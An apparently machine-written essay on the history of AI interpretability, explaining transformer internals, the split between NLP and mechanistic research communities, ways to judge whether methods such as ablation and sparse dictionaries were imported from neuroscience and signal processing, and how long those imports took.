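# Imported and native advances in AI interpretability, and how long the imports took

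## Interpretability and the question of where its ideas come from

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what information a neural network represents and which steps lead from its input to its output. It is needed because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody can tell how the network works just by looking at the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

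Some of interpretability's main methods came from neuroscience, signal processing, statistics, game theory and the study of causation, while others have no clear outside source. Working out how much of the field's progress was imported requires some knowledge of neural networks and the people who study them.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most current work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For example, given the text "Michelle Obama and her husband Barack", a good model should give "Obama" a high probability of coming next. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

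The first step is the embedding. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it replaces each of the six tokens with that token's row. (Models handle word order separately, in different ways.) A row may have a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each row then starts a running total. Every layer computes something from the total and adds the result back, so the vector at "Barack" after the last layer is the embedding of "Barack" plus everything the layers added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

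Each layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. At "Barack", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at all six positions so far and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then transforms each vector, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and puts the sum into the residual stream at "Barack". In symbols, the output of a head at position $i$ is

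$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on it, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training. The attention weights settle where the information comes from and the matrices settle what the head copies, and Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study these separately. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the second token would carry information about "Obama" to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

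The feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a simple non-linear function (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues associate these layers with transforming features and retrieving facts, so the surname that goes with a famous first name could well be added here too.

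The last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final vector at "Barack" by a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Because the final vector is a sum, the scores split into parts as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as

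$$\text{logits} = x^{0} W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{feed-forward output})\, W_U ,$$

with $x^0$ for the embedding. With made-up numbers: say the embedding of "Barack" contributes 3 to the score of "Obama", the heads 2 and the feed-forward layers 1. The total is 6. If the runner-up scores 4, the model rates "Obama" about seven times as probable, since $e^2$ is roughly 7.4. The contribution from the embedding alone has a real counterpart. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers at all, only embedding and unembedding, can do no better than learn which token tends to follow which, and they give "Barack" and "Obama" as the sort of pair that this direct path helps to cover in larger models.

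The sum has to account for the rescaling that transformers apply to the vector before each part of a layer, though for any single input this is roughly multiplication by a constant. A more serious limitation is that the sum counts only what a component adds to the score directly. A head may matter mainly through what later layers compute from its output, and finding that out requires intervening in the network and seeing what changes.

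### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Researchers use "neuron" in different ways. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the numbers inside a feed-forward layer just after the non-linear function, while Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply it to any single number in a layer's output. The narrower use makes sense because the non-linear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual numbers a special status. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

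A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each activation. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations extend in that direction. Ferrando and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. The idea of features as directions goes back at least to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied the image classifier InceptionV1. In the easy case, a feature lines up with a single neuron. But Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read a network neuron by neuron, because if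 a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out part of a network's computation. In InceptionV1, for example, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. In language models, the parts are often attention heads and feed-forward layers. A common test of a proposed circuit is whether it recovers the full model's performance on the task. Passing that test doesn't rule out other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour, so a circuit is usually a partial explanation.

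### Two communities

People looked inside neural networks well before they had a name for doing so. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper in which David Rumelhart and colleagues presented backpropagation, the standard training method, because they also examined their network's weights and activations to work out the rule it had learned. But two later groups, which for some years had little contact with each other, did most to shape how language models are studied today. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this history in *Mechanistic?*.

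The older group formed within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers process human language. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of how recurrent networks, the dominant models in NLP before transformers, represent grammar. They trained small classifiers to extract linguistic information from activations, mapped attention weights, and looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track to its main conference.

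The "mechanistic" group began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term mechanistic interpretability, and it entered public use with the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened in March 2020, when he and his co-authors were at OpenAI. He has since explained that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Saliency maps were then the dominant approach in computer vision, though doubts about them were growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the study of circuits was new within computer vision. Researchers from the project later moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 Elhage and colleagues turned to transformers, which they hoped to reverse-engineer much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when applied to language, these goals and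 methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

Differences in background, motivation and publishing habits, more than in technique, kept the two groups apart. Many newcomers to the mechanistic group came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about this work, and mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for lack of interest. When mechanistic papers reached academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers reinvented known tools. According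 to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side, and their own earlier papers are part of the history they tell. Their evidence for the clash is largely social-media posts. At least some newcomers also knew their predecessors' work. Elhage and colleagues discuss earlier research on attention heads and on BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, and say that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They saw their aim as different because they wanted to explain the mechanism from end to end, while earlier papers described attention patterns.

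Still, the separation has muddled the record of who did what first. In a popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. So researchers' own accounts of where the field's ideas came from are unreliable and have to be checked against the original papers.

The groups have since moved closer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reports on a competition at the NLP workshop that extended a benchmark for mechanistic methods. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics, along with "adapting and applying analysis techniques from other disciplines, such as neuroscience". The mechanistic researchers still have their own venue, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop,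 whose organisers called for papers for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*).

### Borrowed ideas and native ones

Interpretability research has borrowed from other disciplines since at least 1991, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence. This statistical technique, which finds the directions along which data vary most, dates from 1901. The import therefore took ninety years counted from the invention of the technique, but only one counted from 1990, when Elman introduced that kind of network. Barez and colleagues, who recount this case, think the sparse autoencoder, a recent tool for finding features, also builds directly on decades of work in another field, namely sparse coding and dictionary learning.

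A single study can also combine old and new methods. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They describe several as classic methods from visual neuroscience, such as showing a neuron artificial curves at many angles and recording when it fires. Three others depend on access to the network's weights, and neuroscientists have nothing like that access to a living brain. The researchers worked out from the connections between neurons how the network detects curves, checked that later neurons use the curve detectors as expected, and rebuilt the detectors by setting every weight by hand.

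How much of interpretability's progress came from other fields matters for forecasts of what AI systems could do as researchers. If most advances were ideas already in print in another field, progress depended on finding those ideas and fitting them to neural networks. If most were native, with no clear outside source, it depended on something else, perhaps long experience with the networks. An AI system with a working knowledge of many literatures might be unusually good at finding and adapting outside ideas, and that skill would be more useful in a field that advances mainly by importing them.

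Eight groups of advances are prominent enough, and well enough documented, to put the question to:

- sparse dictionaries, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set;
- activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes;
- toy models of superposition, small networks built to study how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions;
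- the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model;
- induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, along with the wider analysis of transformer circuits;
- linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information activations contain, and measures of how similar two networks' representations are;
- influence functions and Shapley values, which trace a prediction to training examples and to parts of the input respectively;
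- steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, and the later relatives of the sparse autoencoder.

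## How to classify an advance and measure its lag

An advance counts as an import only if someone carried the idea into interpretability from another field. Two people with similar problems can reach similar solutions independently, so a resemblance between an old idea and a new one is only a reason to look for the route by which the old idea reached the new work.

An advance is an import if its authors demonstrably took its core idea from another field, and a near import if they took it from another part of machine learning. A convergent reinvention matches an older idea from elsewhere, but its authors arrived at it independently. A native advance has no clear outside source for its core idea. Some advances, such as the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, are mixed cases, with distinguishable imported and native parts that both matter.

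The word "core" excludes background tools such as calculus, which nearly every paper in the field uses. "Demonstrably" means that an advance counts as imported only if there is evidence of the borrowing. Ideas that were borrowed without a trace will be misclassified as native, so a tally will tend to undercount imports. "Native" is always provisional, since it only means that nobody has found a source yet.

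### Evidence of borrowing

The best evidence of an import is a first paper that cites a source and credits it with the method. Most citations are weaker evidence, because authors often add a famous precursor after finishing the work, as a courtesy or because a reviewer asked for it. A source can also be too familiar to cite. Hardly anyone who fits a line by least squares cites Legendre or Gauss.

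The timing of a citation helps classify an advance. If the first version doesn't mention the link to an older field, and the citation appears only after readers point it out, the researchers probably reinvented the idea. This is unusually easy to check in interpretability, because so much of the work first appeared as blog posts and preprints with public comments and dated revisions. But a late citation may also come from an author who half remembered a lecture and only later tracked down the reference.

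An author's training is evidence of what they could have known. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers between the field's two communities by how the lead authors entered the field and whom they are close to. Such biographical evidence works for classifying communities but is weaker for tracing ideas. A doctorate in neuroscience shows that someone had access to an idea but not whether they used it, and people also read outside their training.

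Shared terms are poor evidence that an advance was imported, since a field can borrow a word more easily than a method. The forum post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* treats "lesion experiments" and activation patching as the same technique, though a lesion removes a part and patching inserts a value from another run. Shared equations are better evidence, particularly if both versions include a detail that the problem didn't require. But mathematicians often reach the same equations independently. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jakob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their posthumous books came out within a year of each other. *Re-inventing Willis* lists many such repeats. Bienaymé and Cournot worked out the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, in the 1840s. Galton and Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s, as did at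 least five more people or teams between 1922 and 1944, including Fisher. The list counts a result as a rediscovery only if the later author reached it by the same mathematical route, which is a sensible rule for interpretability too.

Another test is whether the work would have looked different without the source. This is the most important test for forecasting, because an import that changed nothing is not evidence that imports drive progress. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can rerun history. The most one can do is look for choices in the work that make sense only given the source.

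### Three measures of delay

Let $S$ be the source date, when someone first published the idea in its home field, and $O$ the opportunity date, when the kind of network or representation to which researchers applied it first existed. Let $F$ be the year of first use in interpreting neural networks, and $T$ the year by which three independent groups, counting the first, had used it. Then

$$\text{raw lag} = F - S$$

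$$\text{adjusted lag} = F - \max(S, O)$$

$$\text{uptake delay} = T - F$$

The raw lag is easy to compute but often misleading, as with the ninety years for Elman's use of principal component analysis. The adjusted lag counts only the years in which somebody could have made the import and nobody did. It depends heavily on how one describes the network, since "any neural network" gives a much longer lag than "a transformer". A negative raw lag means that the idea appeared in interpretability first, which rules out an import. The uptake delay is the time between an idea's first use and its adoption by other people.

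The source date is ambiguous when an idea passed through an intermediate field before reaching interpretability. For sparse coding, the idea behind sparse dictionaries, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) cites a neuroscience paper from 1996 and a machine-learning paper from 2013. Mechanistic researchers, including Sharkey, took up the method in 2022, so the lag is 26 years from neuroscience or 9 from machine learning. The raw lag should run from the original field, because time spent in an intermediate field is part of the delay. The label should depend on which paper the researchers used. The advance is an import if they drew on the neuroscience paper or knew both, and a near import if they drew only on the machine-learning paper. If they knew both, the intermediate field should be noted beside the lag.

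### A worked example: ablation

To ablate part of a system is to remove it and see what goes wrong. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut out parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and recorded which abilities they lost. Paul Broca relied on damage that had occurred naturally. In 1861 he examined the brain of a patient who had lost his speech and found a lesion in the left frontal lobe.

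Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky removed parts from artificial networks in 1988, in a paper on what they called skeletonization. They defined the relevance of a unit $i$ as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i},$$

where $E$ is the network's error on its training examples. Computing this directly takes a separate pass through the data for every unit. To avoid that, they multiplied each unit's output by a number $\alpha_i$, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is gone, and estimated the relevance from the slope of the error at 1:

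$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}.$$

Backpropagation gives the slopes for all the units at once. Mozer and Smolensky then removed the units with the lowest relevance. They wanted smaller networks that generalised better, but they also wanted to understand what a network had learned, so 1988 can count as the year of first use in interpretability.

In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced "Optimal Brain Damage", a method for removing individual weights from a neural network. They estimated the harm from deleting a weight $w$ as $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and deleted the weights with the lowest values. The name is a joke and the formula comes from a Taylor expansion, so classifying the method by its vocabulary would wrongly place it under neuroscience.

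Thirty years later, researchers pruned attention heads in much the same way. Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, and the model lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig also found in 2019 that they could remove many heads from a trained model with little harm. They gave each head a multiplier and scored the head by the average size of the slope of the error with respect to that multiplier. This is very nearly Mozer and Smolensky's formula. They related their score to the pruning literature, including the work by LeCun's group, so this is a near import.

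In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues at Google DeepMind deleted neurons from image classifiers, a method called ablation. The company's announcement credited decades of experimental neuroscience with inspiring the approach. The team also took a question from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had long paid special attention to cells that respond to one kind of thing, and the team asked whether such selective neurons matter more to a network than the others. They found that selective neurons don't matter more. This work is an import, but mainly because of the question, since machine learning researchers had known about deleting neurons for thirty years.

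Mozer and Smolensky certainly had access to the lesion study, since both belonged to a circle of cognitive scientists who modelled the mind with networks. But the likeness between their method and a lesion study doesn't prove that they imported it, because removing parts is common across the experimental sciences and beyond. Geneticists knock out genes, ecologists remove a species from a stretch of shore, and mechanics pull fuses.

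This objection seems right for the idea of removal alone, but lesion studies also include specific methods for making removal informative. Neuroscientists perform sham operations to check that the surgery itself didn't cause the deficit. They also look for double dissociations, where damage to one area impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another area does the reverse. If a paper on networks had used these methods under the same names, they would probably have been borrowed. Skeletonization uses a derivative and the difference between two errors. It would probably have looked the same without Flourens's lesion experiments on pigeons, so it is best classed as native.

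| Ablation of | First use | Label | Source date | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in small networks | 1988 | Native | None (1824 if lesion studies count) | None (164 years) | None (2 years, from backpropagation in 1986) |
| Neurons in image classifiers | 2018 | Import | 1824 | 194 years | 29 or 6 years |
| Attention heads | 2019 | Near import | 1989 | 30 years | 2 years, from the transformer in 2017 |

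The two figures for image classifiers depend on whether the opportunity dates from 1989, when convolutional networks were first trained by backpropagation, or from 2012, when large ones began to take over computer vision. The definition doesn't settle which date to use, so a difference of a few years between two adjusted lags doesn't mean much. Each label applies to a particular first use. The table treats each kind of ablation as its own advance, and ablation as a whole has no single label because different people came to it by different routes.

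The uptake delay is no more certain. After 1988, the next well-known studies that removed internal parts of a trained network to explain it were by a Stanford group in 2016 and by Morcos and colleagues in 2018, a delay of about thirty years. But by 1989 psychologists were damaging networks to see if the networks made the same reading errors as people with brain injuries, and Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a detailed study of this kind in 1991. If that study counts as interpretability, the delay drops to three years.

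### The dispute over neuroscience

Sharkey makes a much broader claim, that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind by means of artificial neural networks. He says the field got from them the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons and overlap with others, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. He also likens the search for inputs that most excite an artificial neuron to what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with cells in the visual cortex in 1959, and causal interventions on networks to burning or cooling parts of a brain. He grants that his view is subjective and that one could just as well place the field within machine learning.

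Most of this evidence shows only that the methods are alike. Sharkey calls them "spiritually identical", but for most of his pairs he gives an older example and a newer one without showing how one led to the other. In the comments on the post, a reader with a background in neuroscience objected that turning something up or down is the most basic experiment there is, and that interpretability researchers would undoubtedly have arrived at ablation on their own. The reader found more specific practices, such as using dimensionality reduction to search for cycles in a network's activations, to be more convincing examples of borrowing. Most of the concepts on the list also date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when AI, psychology and neuroscience overlapped so much that it is hard to say which field an idea belonged to.

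Sharkey's argument depends heavily on grouping connectionism with neuroscience. He cites a 1990 paper by Smolensky, who also trimmed networks in 1988, for the idea that representations can be superimposed on one another. Smolensky was a theorist of artificial networks, so when people who study artificial networks today take up his idea, it is at most a near import.

Sharkey's own history also contains a counterexample to the idea that interpretability inherited its concepts from neuroscience. Neuroscientists described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998. Twenty years later, polysemantic neurons caused what Sharkey calls a crisis in interpretability, which he blames on the field's failure to import the older view. They shouldn't have surprised a field that had inherited its concepts from neuroscience. When readers asked what followed from this history, Sharkey guessed that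 knowing the older literature would have saved interpretability some time, though not a huge amount.

### How often people find the same thing twice

How much a likeness between two ideas proves depends on how often people reach the same idea independently. In a 1961 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton discussed 264 cases of independent discovery, which he called multiples. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, date these cases to between 1600 and 1950. Two people made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and between four and nine in the rest. In about a fifth of the cases, the discoveries fell within a single year. In about a third, they were ten years or more apart, so the later discoverer could often have read the earlier one's work but evidently hadn't.

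Merton, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, held that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", and that it is the ones made only once that need explaining. On that view, interpretability researchers would have reached most of the imported ideas anyway, and importing them only saved time.

A list of cases can't establish this, because it doesn't include the discoveries that nobody duplicated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looks for actual rates and finds low ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had at some point seen someone else publish their result first, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, that makes about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a central database records almost every protein model before publication, the figure is 2.9%. Clancy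 then supposes that a researcher drops an idea and that the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2 to 3% a year. The chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67 .$$

The calculation is rough, and Clancy thinks duplication is more common for ideas that people can tell will be important. Still, it isn't safe to assume that somebody else would have thought of an ordinary idea.

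One study Clancy draws on, *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020), is closer to interpretability because it concerns imports. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in evolutionary medicine papers. A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another discipline. By Clancy's count, 197 of 3,488 lasting new words, or 5.6%, entered through more than one paper in the same year. Painter and colleagues then checked citations and co-authorship for 22 simultaneous innovative papers and found that 19 were independent. This is about the best check possible from published records, though it can't detect a conversation at a conference.

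Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's main claim was right, but their measure seems too loose to show that. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one, and treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiples. The number of discoverers per case had a long tail, which doesn't fit Merton's model of independent chance hits. Two papers can also displace the same reference without making the same discovery or being independent. For example, Li and colleagues highlight the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

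A match between interpretability and another field is stronger evidence of borrowing when the idea is less obvious. Anyone might think of removing a part, so a match there is almost no evidence. When few people would think of an idea, coincidence is less likely, and it is worth searching hard for a route by which it could have reached interpretability.

### The complaints about reinvention

NLP researchers began complaining in earnest in 2023, mostly in short, irritated posts. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their representations, but said it ignored about five years of work on the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected these posts, add that the ignored work included direct precedents and better baselines. In 2024 Tim Davidson described watching mechanistic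 interpretability researchers "rediscover" curved structures in activation space, and recommended older work that would let them skip some steps.

The posts have two weaknesses as evidence about origins. Many of them concern work from NLP, so even if their complaints are fair, they provide little evidence about imports from outside AI. They also don't separate undeclared near imports, where the author knew the earlier work and didn't cite it, from convergent reinventions, where the author had never seen it. The two look the same to an outsider, and a complaint that a paper is "not new" fits both.

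Reinvention wastes effort, but it can be useful. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that a published finding can go unnoticed and enter the science only when someone finds it again. He also thought that independent discoveries help confirm a finding. If neuroscientists and interpretability researchers separately conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, that is some reason to believe it.

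When two groups reach the same result independently, how much reason that gives to trust it depends on whether they could have made the same mistake. Merton noted that people have also arrived at errors independently. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, observes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools when they don't borrow them, and warns that the tools have the same defects in both fields. For instance, silencing a group of neurons can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this danger in 2017 on a simulated microprocessor. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not two other games. The chip has no circuit for Donkey Kong, and those transistors were most likely part of some general operation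 such as addition.

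## Sparse dictionaries, from visual neuroscience and signal processing

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, hoping that each direction corresponds to one feature. That would avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons. The mathematics dates from the 1990s, when neuroscientists used it to explain cells in the visual cortex and engineers used it to break signals into simple waveforms. One of those neuroscientists later helped apply it to a transformer, so this import is unusually well documented.

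### Sparse coding

Sparse coding approximates a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx Da ,$$

where the columns of the matrix $D$ are the dictionary's directions and the entries of $a$ are the amounts of each direction to use. Nearly all of those entries are zero. The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than $x$ has dimensions. Infinitely many choices of $a$ can then reproduce $x$ exactly, and the demand for sparsity picks among them. A common way to impose it is to minimise

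$$\lVert x - Da \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and every direction has length one. A dictionary that contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reproduce $x$ with a single coefficient of 5, while the horizontal and vertical directions would need coefficients of 3 and 4. The penalty is $5\lambda$ for the single direction and $7\lambda$ for the pair, so the sparser solution has the lower total.

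Training alternates between finding the best coefficients $a$ for each example while $D$ is fixed, and adjusting $D$ to reduce the remaining error while those coefficients are fixed. Engineers in signal processing had mostly worked on the first step. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, which picks waveforms one at a time from a ready-made dictionary. Scott Chen, David Donoho and Michael Saunders later proposed minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead.

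Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned the dictionary from data. They wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest and trained a dictionary of 192 patterns on about 400,000 patches. Most of the patterns became small, tilted stripes much like the ones that excite simple cells. The stripes were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long in the cortex. They also ran principal component analysis for comparison, which gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble those that excite any known cell.

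Olshausen and Field concluded that the goals of preserving information and keeping the code sparse were enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They also tested the algorithm on artificial images made from known parts, and it recovered those parts. They used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, but the method allowed for more patterns than pixels. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on this overcomplete case.

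### Replacing the search with a single pass

The search has to run afresh for every vector, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder avoids it by training a small network to estimate the coefficients in one pass. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that did most to popularise the method, write it as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

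The encoder matrix $W_e$ computes a score for each feature from the input, the biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ shift the scores, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result, $f$, takes the place of $a$. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_d$ are the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on $f$.

For a small example, let activation space have two dimensions and let the model use three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

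$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

With the biases set to zero, the encoder scores an input by its dot product with each direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the input is $(2, 0)$ and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into $(2, 0, 0)$, from which the decoder correctly returns $(2, 0)$ after one pass.

Now add the second feature with strength 1. The input becomes $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.87)$ and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder's answer is $(1.5, 0, 0)$. This understates the first feature and omits the second, because the two directions partly cancel. Olshausen and Field's search corrects for such overlaps. Each coefficient starts from its score, and the algorithm then subtracts whatever the other active directions contributed to that score. The dot product of any two directions here is −0.5, so if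 one ignores the penalty, the corrections are

$$a_1 = 1.5 + 0.5\,a_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.5\,a_1 ,$$

while $a_3$ stays at zero. Starting from $a_1 = 1.5$, successive rounds give $a_2 = 0.75$, $a_1 = 1.88$, $a_2 = 0.94$ and $a_1 = 1.97$, and the values approach the true strengths of 2 and 1.

No choice of encoder weights would solve the problem in one pass. To get the first feature right whenever it occurs with the second, its row of weights $w$ must satisfy $w \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot d_2 = 0$. To get it right alongside the third, $w \cdot d_3$ must also be 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so the three products must also add up to zero, and these add up to 1. A bias can't help, because it would add the same amount at every strength.

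O'Neill and Klindt prove this in general in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They consider $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $M < N$ and at most $K \geq 2$ features active at once. They assume that $M$ is large enough for compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to guarantee that an ideal search would find the right features. An encoder made of one linear map and one non-linear function still can't recover them all. They first note that the scores come from only $M$ numbers, so they can vary in at most $M$ independent ways, while the features vary in $N$. They then show that the non-linear function can't make up the difference. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because an autoencoder spreads, or amortises, the computation for the search over its training.

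It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, full sparse coding matched the true coefficients over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder. But this data was built to fit the assumptions of sparse coding. O'Neill and Klindt also tried a stronger encoder, with one hidden layer, on activations from the small language model GPT-2. The normalised error fell from 0.062 to 0.051 at about the same sparsity, and the features were about as easy to interpret as before.

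Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of dictionary learning before settling on the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a full search might be "too strong". A model's feed-forward layers have much the same structure as the encoder, so a stronger method might find features that the model itself couldn't recover. O'Neill and Klindt think this is too cautious, because a transformer's activations are the product of many rounds of processing. The worry fits the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, which had a single layer. Only linear steps and a rescaling came between its activations and the logits. The worry is weaker for a large model in which dozens of layers follow the activations.

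### From word vectors to large models

Sparse coding first reached neural representations through word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words. Programs such as word2vec, released in 2013, learn them from which words occur near each other. The individual numbers rarely mean anything. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to four existing sets of word vectors. In the two largest sets, they turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, over 90% of them zero. Across all four sets, using the new vectors as inputs improved results on language tasks by 4.2 points on average. To test whether people could make sense of the vectors, they showed three judges four words that scored high on one dimension and an intruder that scored low. The judges spotted the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with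 the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, January 2016) used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses, such as clothing and a drawn match, would have as separate words. Each weight is that sense's share of the word's uses. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up words, trained new vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. With a thousand pairs, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for one standard type of word vector and 0.72 for another. They then used sparse coding to pick out the senses from about 2,000 shared directions, which they called atoms of discourse. They described their technique as "just sparse coding,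 useful in neuroscience", and named the work by Faruqui's team as an inspiration.

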